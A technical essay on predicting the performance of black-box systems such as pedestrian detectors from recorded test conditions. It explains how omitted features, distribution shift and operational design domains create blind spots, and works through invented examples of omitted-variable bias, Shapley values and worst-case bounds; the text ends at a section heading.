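# Modelling what influences the performance of black-box systems, and the blind spots left by missing features

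## What it means to model the factors behind a system's performance

A black-box system is one that an analyst studies only through its inputs and outputs, either because its inner workings are unavailable or because the analysis does not use them. A purchased software component is a black box to its buyer. A deep neural network, a program that learns its task from examples by adjusting a very large number of parameters, is nearly one even to the engineers who trained it. They can read every parameter, but Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the features such a network extracts are mostly counterintuitive to people, which leaves evaluators with little beyond statistical testing.

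One approach is to record the conditions in which the system succeeds and fails, then fit a model that predicts its performance from those conditions. This requires no access to the system's internals, but it depends on someone having recorded the conditions that matter.

### A pedestrian detector and its misses

Evaluators first need a performance measure, a number that expresses how well a system does its task. A pedestrian detector, for example, is a program in a car that marks the people in camera images. Its usual performance measure is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians present that it fails to mark. The survey *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (2024) compares detectors by miss rate, with separate figures for day and night.

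Which factors influence performance depends partly on how performance is measured. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Its network examines 12 images in a row, and the surrounding software confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. A miss on one image therefore lowers the network's measured performance but may not affect the system's. For road vehicles, Abrecht and colleagues note that nearby objects usually matter more for safety than distant ones, so a rate that counts all objects equally can be a poor guide to how safely the car will drive.

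Suppose evaluators test the detector on 1,000 pedestrians and record the distance and lighting for each. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Distance | Lighting | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 metres | Day | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Under 30 metres | Night | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Over 30 metres | Day | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Over 30 metres | Night | 100 | 40 | 40% |

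The overall miss rate is 8.4%, which describes none of the four rows well. Distance and lighting are performance factors, which are properties of the input, the surroundings or the set-up that change how well the system performs. The evaluators' notes on them are metadata, which are recorded descriptions of a test case kept separate from the raw input. The detector never receives these notes. The table is a crude factor model, a statistical model that predicts the system's success or error from recorded performance factors. A regression equation could make the same kind of prediction with more factors and with factors that vary continuously.

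The factors in this small table interact. Darkness doubles the miss rate for near pedestrians and quadruples it for distant ones, so the size of its effect depends on distance. Real detectors seem to show similar interactions. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares detectors that locate pedestrians in three dimensions, and its results suggest that the influence of some factors varies with the other recorded conditions.

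The 40% in the last row is easy to misread as a risk that every distant pedestrian runs equally at night. A trained network whose parameters no longer change has no such lottery in it. As Pai explains, an identical input always produces an identical response, right or wrong, and the failure probability of such a model is the total frequency of the inputs on which it errs. The 40 missed pedestrians must therefore have differed from the 60 others in something that reached the detector, and the table has no column for it. (Systems that draw random numbers as they run, as many language models do when they choose words, can give different answers to the same input.)

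### What the evaluator lacks and what the system lacks

Suppose street lamps account for much of the difference. Of the 100 distant pedestrians at night, 80 were on lit streets, where the detector missed 24 (30%). The other 20 were on unlit streets, where it missed 16 (80%). Street lighting is then an omitted feature, meaning a performance factor missing from the features that either the factor model or the system itself can use. This definition covers two faults that people often confuse.

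In the lamp example, the evaluators are at fault because they left street lamps out of their table. The detector already responds to lamplight, which changes the pixels in the camera image. The table's 40% figure is correct for the mix of streets in the test but wrong for lit and unlit streets separately, so a forecast based on it will be wrong wherever the mix differs. Recording the lamps and splitting the row would fix this. The detector would perform no better than before, but its operator could keep it off unlit roads.

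A different fault arises when the system lacks an input it needs. On an unlit road, a person in dark clothes beyond the reach of the headlights may send so little light to an ordinary camera that the image is practically identical to one of an empty road. A detector that gives the same answer to the same image must then be wrong in one of the two cases. More training images from the same camera will not help, but a thermal camera might, because it registers body heat. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, observe that choosing sensors requires understanding the intended operating conditions, and that the data a system gathers will typically be partial and imperfect for physical, timing and financial reasons.

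Evaluators may know all about this kind of gap. They can use a map to identify unlit roads, count the detector's misses and predict them accurately, while the detector keeps missing people. A missing feature can make predictions of a system's performance worse without affecting the performance itself, or the reverse.

A blind spot is a set of conditions in which the system does much worse than expected because a feature that would reveal the problem is missing. If the evaluators' data has no column for street lamps, they will expect the detector to do better on unlit roads than it does. If the data has that column but the car can't detect that it has turned into an unlit road, its software will keep relying on the detector as before. If neither the evaluators nor the car has the feature, there is no warning until the misses accumulate.

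Blind spots often concern a subgroup, a set of cases that share a property, whether or not anyone recorded that property. In tests of eight pedestrian detectors, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found higher miss rates at night than by day. The average gap in miss rate between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians was 0.15 percentage points by day and 3.16 at night, and the gap between children and adults widened from 22.45 to 25.48 points. Evaluators who had tested only by day, or who had not labelled skin tone, would have had almost no sign of the skin-tone gap. The age gap was already large by day, but evaluators needed to have recorded age to find it.

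A proxy is a recorded feature that correlates with an omitted one and partly makes up for its absence. If the evaluators had noted "town" or "country" for each pedestrian, that column would have captured much of the effect of the street lamps, since towns have more of them. A proxy works only as long as the correlation holds. If a town switches off its lamps at midnight, the factor model will still predict lit-street performance for its dark streets.

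A factor can also be recorded in the test data but vary so little that, for practical purposes, it is missing. In the data used to study three-dimensional detectors, the lowest temperature was 21.7°C, so no analysis of that data could establish the effect of cold weather. Weather had a fairly small influence on the results, and the study identifies the limited diversity of weather in the data as the main potential problem.

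### When the mix of cases changes

All of this can stay hidden while the system meets the same sort of cases as in the test. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in the test data and the mix in use. Among its many possible causes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

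How much a shift harms a factor model's predictions depends on what changes. In a covariate shift, the recorded features change in frequency, but performance at given feature values stays the same. Suppose the detector is installed in vans that work mostly at night, so that the four rows of the table now hold 100, 500, 100 and 300 pedestrians. At the old miss rates, it will miss 2, 20, 10 and 120 of them, or 15.2% in all. This is nearly twice the rate in the test, but evaluators can predict it correctly by applying the old miss rates to the new counts.

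In a conditional shift, performance changes even at the same values of the recorded features. Suppose the detector is moved to a district with no street lamps, while the numbers of near, far, day and night cases stay the same. It now misses 80% of distant pedestrians at night, and if the miss rates in the other rows don't change, the overall rate is 12.4% instead of the 8.4% calculated from the table. The detector and its response to lamplight are unchanged. If the table had included a column for lamps, the move would have been a covariate shift, and the evaluators could have forecast the result. An omitted feature can therefore keep evaluators from predicting a change, although conditional shifts have other causes too, such as a software update that alters the detector.

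Authors define these terms in slightly different ways. Hodge and colleagues apply "covariate shift" to the raw inputs, meaning that the frequency of the inputs changes while the correct label for each stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Such a model may do very badly because it never learned from dark images, so performance may not hold up under a covariate shift in their sense.

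### The operational design domain

Makers of safety-critical systems deal with changing conditions partly by declaring in advance which conditions they have designed for, known as the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that the car industry commonly uses and that Abrecht and colleagues quote, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. More detailed standards name the individual conditions.

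Aviation uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) more widely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) gives guidance for machine-learning applications in Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence. A proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026, extends the guidance to further techniques and more advanced automation. In Issue 2, EASA reserves the name "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and gives each machine-learning component its own, more detailed ODD. That ODD consists of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

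In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the taxonomy of an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how they are related. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They consider some ranges quite evident but many of the relations almost impossible to define beforehand. They regard every ODD as an approximation of real conditions.

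EASA's glossary defines a "novelty" as data that lies inside the ODD according to its existing parameters, but would fall outside if the ODD had at least one more parameter. For example, an ODD that permits driving on dry roads at night but does not mention street lamps also permits driving on unlit roads. Checking the listed parameters will not reveal the omission, because they are all in range.

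### Being inside the ODD and resembling the training data

People write an ODD in concepts such as rain, road type or time of day, but a network receives pixels. "Light rain, urban road" covers a practically endless variety of images, with different reflections, coats and shop fronts. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description, and that nobody can in practice determine the full set of relevant properties. Some of the literature blurs the difference between an ODD and the data from which a network learned. For example, *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, and defines a network's domain by its training data.

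A situation can be inside a system's operational design domain (ODD) but missing from its training data, or outside the ODD but similar to the training data. Electric scooters, for example, appeared on city streets after many data sets were complete. A dry city street in daylight may meet every condition in an ODD and still contain a scooter rider. Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A car whose ODD ends at the city boundary can also cross that boundary onto an ordinary street where its camera images look just like those in training. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish the cases. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the training data cover it poorly. The network may also have failed to learn some signs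 that the data cover well enough.

As that last case shows, resemblance to the training data does not guarantee correct output either. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and measured how often a network classified them correctly. Accuracy was 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1, 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. No point on that scale clearly marks where the images stop resembling the training data. The network also correctly classified a heavily brightened picture of a cat and misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. An evaluator therefore has to establish whether the ODD permits a case, whether the training data contained anything like it, and whether the system handles it correctly, which is the only one of the three that concerns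 performance.

### The kinds of evidence

Different questions about missing features need different kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs show how omitting a feature must affect a factor model under stated assumptions. Regressions on test data measure how much of a system's error the recorded conditions explain, and studies of language models test whether a task's features predict success on new tasks. Repeated runs under fixed settings show the variation that those settings don't explain. Because experimenters know which feature they hid, experiments with planted failures can test whether a search finds it. Comparisons across places, groups and periods test whether a forecast made for one holds for another. Practitioners can list relevant conditions in advance, and incident investigations can reveal conditions they missed.

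## What the mathematics says about a missing feature

### The averaging identity

Let x stand for the recorded features of a test case, u for the omitted feature and L for the error, which is 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it marks them. The expected error at x, written E[L | x], is the average of L over all cases with features x. This is the detector's miss rate under those conditions, and a factor model estimates it when it fits the test data as closely as x allows.

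To see what goes into this number, divide the cases at x according to their value of u. Each part has its own miss rate, E[L | x, u], and makes up a share P(u | x) of the cases. The miss rate for all of them together is the average of the separate rates, weighted by the shares:

E[L | x] = Σ P(u | x) · E[L | x, u], summed over all values of u

This follows from the definition of an average. It requires no assumption about how the detector works or about what causes its misses.

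Most of this section uses the example of an invented detector. The detector's evaluators record only whether each test case occurred by day or at night, not whether the road was wet. The road was wet in 10% of test cases, both by day and at night.

| | Miss rate, dry | Miss rate, wet | Average with 10% wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Day | 1% | 2% | 1.1% |

The night figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and the day figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%. Both are correct averages for the test, but the miss rate on any night is either 2% or 20%.

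The average combines separate miss rates, which are properties of the detector, with shares, which depend on the place and season of the test. A factor model fitted to x merges them, and nobody can separate them again from x and L alone. A detector that missed 38% of pedestrians on wet nights and 2% on dry nights, tested where 5% of nights were wet, would also have an average night miss rate of 3.8%.

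### How little of this shows in the fit

An analyst might hope that leaving out something as important as rain would make the factor model fit badly. The variance of L, which is its average squared distance from its mean, measures how much the outcomes differ from case to case. For an outcome that is always 0 or 1 and averages p, the variance is p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

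Var(L | x) = average of Var(L | x, u) + variance of E[L | x, u]

The first part is the variance among cases with the same x and u. The second is the variance of the miss rates for different values of u around their average. Adding a column for u would explain this second part.

In the example, the total variance is 0.038 × 0.962 = 0.0366. The part due to wetness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0029, or about 8%. This share is small even though wetness multiplies the risk of a miss by ten, because the detector still finds four out of five pedestrians on a wet night, so knowing about the rain does little to predict any single outcome. The rarity of rain does not explain the small share, which would be only 8.3% if half of the nights were wet.

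R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variance that a model explains. If 30% of all cases occur at night, a model with only the day-or-night column has an R² of 0.8%, and a model with the exact miss rate for all four combinations has an R² of 5.5%. An analyst who saw either number alone would probably call it a poor fit, and couldn't tell that a dangerous condition was missing. Testing the model on cases held back from the fitting would not help either. If those cases come from the same test, they contain the same 10% of wet cases, so their miss rate will match the model's 3.8%.

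The other 92% of the variance on nights also has causes. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the misses on a wet night must differ from the hits in some further property of the images, such as glare or dark clothing. A factor model of such a system always omits some features. Whether an omitted feature matters depends on how much it changes the miss rate and whether it will become more or less common, and R² doesn't measure either well.

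### A floor under the prediction error

The variance at fixed x also limits how accurate any factor model can be. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit in studying the efficiency of Google's computing clusters. A model must make the same prediction for two cases with identical recorded features, so if their outcomes differ, the prediction is wrong for at least one. For a group of such cases, the single prediction with the lowest mean squared error is their mean outcome, and that error equals the variance within the group.

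An evaluator can therefore calculate a floor on the mean squared error without choosing a model. The evaluator groups test cases that have identical recorded features, computes the variance of the outcomes in each group, and averages these variances, weighted by group size. In the example, the variance is 0.0366 among night cases and 0.0109 among day cases. With 30% of cases at night, the floor is 0.0186. No algorithm that receives only the day-or-night column can have a lower mean squared error on these cases. Adding a column for wetness would lower the floor to 0.0177.

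The estimate should weight each group by its size. Akhauri and colleagues use a plain average over groups, which is right when all groups are equally large. Here a plain average would give 0.0237, and a model that predicted 3.8% and 1.1% would score below that supposed minimum.

An analyst can use the comparison to decide where to put effort. A better algorithm may help a model whose error is well above the floor, because the model is making poor use of its columns, but a model already at the floor can improve only with new columns. The floor doesn't identify the missing column, however, and it includes any true randomness in the outcome along with the effect of omitted features. It also requires several cases per group. If the columns include an exact time stamp, each case forms its own group with a variance of zero, so the floor falls to zero even though the rain is still missing.

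### Omitted-variable bias

Analysts often want to predict the miss rate and also to know how much each factor contributes to it. In a linear regression, a factor's contribution is its coefficient, the difference in expected error between cases that differ by one unit in that factor and match on the other recorded features. A coefficient can be wrong even when the regression predicts the miss rate correctly.

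In a second set of figures, rain is more common at night, with wetness affecting 10% of day cases and 30% of night cases. The miss rate is 1% in dry daytime cases. Night adds 1 percentage point and wetness adds 10, whatever the other conditions. The average miss rate is then 2% by day and 5% at night, so night appears to add 3 points in a regression that omits wetness.

The general rule is

apparent effect = true effect + (effect of u) × (difference in the frequency of u)

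which here gives 1 + 10 × 0.20 = 3. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the second term as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". Where a regression has other columns, both quantities are what remains after accounting for those columns. The rule comes from the algebra of least squares, so it holds whether or not the coefficients describe causes. To read the 1 point as the true effect of darkness, an analyst must also assume that nothing else of importance is missing. Adding every available column is no safe way to achieve this, since Cinelli and Hazlett warn that indiscriminate additions can create bias or make it larger.

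More test cases would narrow the margin of error around the 3 points but would not correct the estimate. The predicted rates of 2% and 5% remain correct for the mix of weather in the test, but anyone who acts on the coefficient will be misled. For example, an operator who fitted better headlights to remove the 3 points could remove at most 1.

### Why importance scores inherit the bias

Flexible models such as neural networks have no simple coefficients, so analysts often rank their features by Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) defines a feature's Shapley value for regression as the average improvement in fit when that feature is added to the model. The average is taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. A widely used variant called SHAP divides a single prediction among the features in the same way.

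This division covers only recorded features. In the second set of figures, where 30% of cases are at night, a model with only the day-or-night column has an R² of 0.67%, all of it attributed to night. If the model also had a column for wetness, 0.37% would be attributed to night and 4.8% to wetness. Leaving out wetness therefore nearly doubles the apparent importance of night.

A biased coefficient distorts how a single prediction is divided among the features. In a linear model, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), "interventional" Shapley values depend on the coefficients. For a case at night, the value for darkness is its coefficient times the difference between 1 and the column's average of 0.3. The biased coefficient gives darkness 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points, whereas the true effect would give 0.7. The Shapley value is calculated correctly in both cases, because it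 describes the fitted model, whose coefficient for darkness includes the effect of rain.

A second, "observational" kind shares credit among correlated features, including those the model doesn't use. In an example from an American health survey, body mass index received credit in a model that did not contain it, because it correlates with features that the model did contain, such as waist circumference. The calculation needed a column for body mass index, so it would give no credit to an omitted feature that nobody recorded, such as wetness.

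Correlation between features can complicate Shapley values even when no feature is missing. When the regression includes wetness, removing night reduces R² by only 0.07 percentage points, yet night's Shapley value is 0.37%, because night is added before wetness in half of the orders and is then credited with the effect of the rain that accompanies it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that Shapley values do not eliminate the effect of correlation between features, contrary to some claims, and that corrections for it introduce other kinds of bias. They prefer a modified version of the simpler method of leaving a feature out and measuring the loss. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) proposes Shapley values for the bias that arises when a feature is related both to the factor under study and to the outcome, but it too divides that bias among observed features only.

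### The move to a wetter city

The first detector's miss rate at night is 2% on dry roads and 20% on wet ones. Its owner now moves it to a city where half of all cases are wet, both by day and at night. The detector and its miss rates for the four combinations of time of day and road condition stay the same. At night it now misses 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11% of pedestrians, and by day it misses 1.5%. With 30% of cases at night in both cities, the overall miss rate rises from 1.91% to 4.35%.

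To derive this in general, write P for the mix of cases in the test and Q for the mix in use, and assume that E[L | x, u] is the same in both. Applying the averaging identity twice and subtracting gives

change in E[L | x] = Σ [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)] · E[L | x, u], summed over all values of u

For a feature that is either present or absent, this equals its effect at x times the change in its frequency at x. That gives 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 points at night and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points by day. This is a conditional shift, but as with the street lamps, it would have been a covariate shift if the data had included a column for the omitted feature.

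The result is again an impact times an imbalance, this time between two cities. In the test, wetness was equally common by day and at night, so the regression coefficient for night had no omitted-variable bias. Night appeared to add 2.7 points, which is the correct average for the test's mix of dry roads, where it adds 1 point, and wet roads, where it adds 18. In the new city the correct average is 9.5 points. An analyst can have an unbiased coefficient and still make a bad forecast, because the effect of night depends on wetness, which is not equally common in the two cities.

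A monitor that compares the recorded features in use with those in the test will find 30% of cases at night in both, so there is no difference to detect, however many cases it collects. The standard correction for covariate shift does not help either. It weights each test case by Q(x)/P(x), so that the test data have the same mix of recorded features as the new place. Here the weights are 0.3/0.3 and 0.7/0.7, both equal to 1, so the forecast remains 1.91%.

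If the share of night cases had also risen to 60%, reweighting would raise the forecast to 2.72%, but the true rate would be 7.2%. Reweighting corrects for the change in x but not for the change in u. In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) consider the essential difference between the two kinds of attribute to be that analysts can adjust for bias only in the ones they observe.

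A proxy for the missing feature would correct part of the error. Suppose the evaluators had recorded whether the windscreen wipers were on, and that wipers run in 80% of wet cases and 5% of dry ones. The share of cases with wipers on would rise from 12.5% in the test to 42.5% in the new city, a change any monitor would detect. Reweighting by this column would raise the forecast for nights from 3.8% to 7.1%, a little under half of the way to the true 11%. The correction is incomplete because the share of wet cases also changes within each wiper group. It rises from 64% in the test to 94% in the new city when wipers are on, and from 2% to 17% when they are off.

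The evaluators can detect the shift by counting misses. Among 300 pedestrians at night, they would expect about 11 misses and find 33. But to count them, someone has to establish where the pedestrians really were, and by then the detector has been in use. A monitor that examined the camera images might react sooner, because wetness is visible in the images even though the evaluators didn't record it.

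### Hidden contexts

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, described this problem in programs that learn continuously, classifying a stream of examples and receiving the correct answer after each one. The right rule may depend on something outside the program's inputs, which they called a hidden context. For instance, "mild weather" means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. When the hidden context changes, the rule connecting the visible features to the correct answer changes too, which is known as concept drift.

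Their practical example came from a computer cluster in which overloaded machines were supposed to pass work to less busy ones. Whether a machine counted as overloaded depended on its workload, meaning how heavily its jobs used the disk, processor and memory. The program that learned to redistribute the work received only the lengths of the disk and processor queues. Here, the queue lengths are x and the workload is u. A factor model has the same problem when it omits rain and the relation between darkness and misses changes with the rain.

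Widmer and Kubat's programs adapt to a hidden context without measuring it. They keep a window of recent examples and fit their rules to those. One version discards a fifth of the window when its accuracy falls or its rules suddenly become complicated, either of which may indicate a change of context. Another version stores old rules and tries them again, because contexts such as seasons return. The approach works only where correct answers arrive quickly, which they rarely do for a detector on the road. *Extracting Hidden Context* instead uses clustering to look for stable contexts in a stored data set, because methods that learn from a whole data set at once assume that it is homogeneous.

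Widmer and Kubat recount from earlier theoretical work that no such program can track a rule that may change without restriction. If the rule jumps at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, there is nothing to learn. Similarly, if u may take any frequency and have any effect, a detector's miss rate in a new place can be anything from 0 to 100%, so no forecast of its performance can guarantee anything without some restriction.

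### Worst-case bounds over subpopulations

One possible restriction is that the new place contains the same kinds of case as the test data, in different proportions. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a model performs on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the test data. The members of a subpopulation need not have a single property in common, and the evaluator chooses which attributes may define it.

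The evaluator estimates the average error for each combination of the chosen attributes, ranks the combinations from worst to best, and averages over the worst share α. In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value-at-risk and is used to measure the average loss in the worst outcomes. When there are many attributes, or some are continuous, the evaluator needs a second model to estimate the average errors, and Li and colleagues derive a correction for that model's inaccuracy.

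The wetter city is a subpopulation of the test data with α = 20%. It consists of all the wet cases (10% of the test data) and a random ninth of the dry ones (another 10%). A valid bound for α = 20% should therefore cover the city's true miss rate of 4.35%, but whether it does depends on the attributes.

| What may define the subpopulation | Highest miss rate in 20% of the test data |
|---|---|
| Day or night | 3.8% |
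| Wetness, with the share of night cases fixed | 4.35% |
| Day or night, and wetness | 4.7% |
| The individual errors | 9.55% |

With the recorded column alone, the bound is 3.8%, which is too low, and it stays there for any smaller α because the night cases are the worst group this column can form. Li and colleagues also propose a certificate of robustness, the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case error is still acceptable. For a tolerance of 5%, the certificate with both attributes is 18%. With day or night alone, the detector passes at every size, so it seems more robust when the evaluators have less information.

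The bound in the last row of the table can be calculated without knowing u. It takes the cases the detector got wrong as the subpopulation, which Li and colleagues describe as the most conservative choice. At worst, an omitted feature picks out exactly these misses, so the bound is the overall miss rate divided by α, here 1.91% / 0.2 = 9.55%. This bound holds for the new city, but it is more than twice the true rate, and it reaches 100% when α is below 1.91%.

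*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) narrows the worst case by holding some features fixed. Its example is a program that diagnoses patients partly from laboratory tests. A new hospital may have similar patients but order those tests more or less often than the hospital that supplied the data. A search over all possible changes would also alter the age distribution, so the method varies only how often tests are ordered for patients with given characteristics. For the detector, the equivalent is to fix the share of night cases and let wetness vary at each time of day. This produces the second row of the table, which matches the new city exactly.

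Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator lacks its claimed correction and that their proof contains errors. This objection concerns estimates from limited data and does not affect the definition of the worst case.

Worst cases can also be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives a medical testing example where the unrestricted worst case is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. To avoid such cases, the paper describes the shift with a few parameters and limits their size. This method also requires the data to have a column for whatever shifts.

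All these bounds assume that the new place has the same kinds of cases as the test, in different proportions. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in the emergency department. Similarly, if the detector's test included no snow, no subpopulation of it includes snow. The bounds also assume that the miss rate for each combination of the chosen attributes stays the same after the move, and an omitted feature breaks this assumption.

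### Bounds for a feature that nobody recorded

Sahoo and colleagues restrict only how much the unrecorded features may shift. The mix of recorded features may change almost freely, but at any given x, no outcome may become more than Γ times as frequent as in the test, or less than 1/Γ times as frequent. Γ = 1 means that unrecorded features have not shifted at all, so ordinary reweighting is valid. They aim to train decision rules that hold up in the worst case, but the same bound applies to an existing detector.

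The worst-case error comes from giving the cases with the largest errors the weight Γ and the others the weight 1/Γ, with the dividing line placed so that the total is still 100%. For an error that is 0 or 1 and rare, the result is Γ times the miss rate in the test. With Γ = 2, the bounds for the example are 7.6% at night and 2.2% by day, or 3.8% overall. With Γ = 3, they are 11.4% and 3.3%, or 5.7% overall. The new city's miss rate at night is 11%, which is 2.9 times the 3.8% in the test, so it is within the bound for Γ = 3 but above the bound for Γ = 2.

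The test data give no reason to choose 3 over 2, so an evaluator has to defend the choice with outside knowledge, such as weather records showing that rain is five times as common in the new city. If only wetness changes, no miss rate can rise by more than a factor of five. This limit is looser than necessary, but it is based on records that people can check, provided someone has thought to consider rain.

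### How strong the omitted feature would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted feature would have to be to overturn a conclusion such as "darkness makes the detector worse". A simple form uses the feature's impact and imbalance directly. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate it with a study of Darfur in which people physically harmed in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 of favourable attitudes towards peace. A sceptic might object that the injured more often lived in the village centre. If they were 25 percentage points more likely to live there, living in the centre would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to account for the whole effect. People who know the villages can then debate whether an effect that large is plausible.

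For features without natural units, Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength by partial R², the share of the variation left over by the recorded features that the omitted one would explain. Two such shares matter, one for the error and one for the factor under study. They combine them into a "robustness value". If both shares are below this value, the omitted feature cannot remove the estimated effect, and if both equal it, the feature is just strong enough to do so. The formula is

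robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f² = R² / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in the error that the factor explains beyond the other recorded features.

In the second set of figures, night appeared to add 3 points, with an R² of 0.67% and a robustness value of 7.9%. Wetness explains 4.5% of the leftover variation in the error and 6.3% of the variation in night. Both are below 7.9%, so wetness can't account for the whole effect of darkness, and it accounts for 2 of the 3 points. With 10,000 test cases, the effect would be about eight times its standard error, which most analysts would regard as overwhelming evidence. That ratio grows with the number of cases, but the robustness value stays the same.

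Cinelli and Hazlett add an extreme scenario in which the omitted features explain all the remaining variation in the error. They would then need to explain only 0.67% of the variation in night to eliminate the effect. This scenario is fairly plausible for a fixed network, because the omitted properties of the image together determine whether the network errs. The analyst then has to judge how closely those properties, as a group, are associated with darkness.

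Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the method from linear regressions to flexible machine-learning models. Their formula for the bias is a product of four terms:

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y grows with the share of leftover variation in the outcome that the omitted feature explains, and C_D grows with how strongly the feature explains the factor under study. The analyst can calculate S, a scale, from the recorded data. ρ is the correlation between the two errors that the omission causes. If ρ is zero, even a feature that strongly explains both the factor and the outcome causes no bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct such an example, in which the feature explains all the remaining variation in both.

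An analyst can bound the bias by setting upper limits on these terms. In the second set of figures, S is 36.5 points. If the analyst assumes only that wetness explains at most 6.3% of the variation in night, and assumes the worst about everything else, the bias could be as large as 9.4 points, three times the estimated effect. If the analyst also assumes that wetness explains at most 4.5% of the leftover variation in the error, the bound falls to 2 points, the actual bias. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), an application at the travel company Booking.com, uses the same formula and notes that the bound stays finite even if the omitted feature explains all the remaining variation in the outcome.

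These limits apply to averages over all cases, which makes them easier to defend than a limit that must hold for every case. Chernozhukov and colleagues make this argument against older methods that restrict how much an omitted feature may change the odds at every value. Such a limit can be infinite even when the feature has little effect overall. The restriction by Γ has a similar structure, so rare weather that made misses twenty times as frequent would require Γ = 20, even if it affected very few pedestrians.

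Both methods require the analyst to assume a maximum strength for u, and the linear version also assumes that a regression including u would give the right answer. In the flexible version, when the recorded factor is either present or absent, comparable cases must occur both with and without it. If it never rained by day, nobody could estimate how much darkness adds in the rain. The bounds also concern the estimated effect of a recorded factor. Chernozhukov and colleagues include the effect of changing the mix of recorded features among their applications, but a change in how often it rains at night is a change in u itself. A high robustness value for the effect of darkness would therefore not have ruled out errors in the wetter city.

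Analysts commonly choose the maximum strength of an omitted feature by comparison with recorded ones, arguing for example that no omitted feature could matter more than distance does. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons of this kind mislead, because the omission has already distorted the apparent strength of the recorded features, and they derive formal bounds to replace them. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that earlier methods can also reach wrong conclusions when the recorded features are correlated with the omitted ones. Such correlation is normal for a detector on the road, since rain comes with clouds, poorer light, slower traffic and pedestrians under umbrellas.

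## Regressions of perception errors on recorded conditions

The calculations so far took the miss rates as known, but for a real detector we have to estimate them from test data. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) introduced the procedure that is now standard for this in automated driving research.

An analyst runs a trained detector on images in which people have marked every object. An object counts as found if the detector put a box of the right class in nearly the right place, and as missed otherwise. The analyst then attaches metadata to each object, such as its distance, its size in the image and how much of it is hidden, and trains a second model to predict from this metadata alone whether the detector found the object. Finally, the analyst ranks the features by their influence on the second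 model's predictions.

Whether an object counts as missed depends partly on settings the analyst chooses. Ponn and colleagues required the detector's box and the true box to share at least half of the area they cover together, and ignored detections with a confidence score below 30%. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, accepted any pedestrian detection centred within two metres of the true position, and set a separate confidence threshold for each detector. Lowering a confidence threshold adds false alarms but turns some misses into detections, so it can change which conditions look difficult.

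False alarms are harder to study because there is no real pedestrian whose posture or degree of occlusion could be recorded. Ponn and colleagues modelled only misses. Kuznietsov and colleagues ran a second analysis for false alarms, in which the only features of the supposed pedestrian were the distance, size and orientation of the detector's bounding box.

### Four measures of influence

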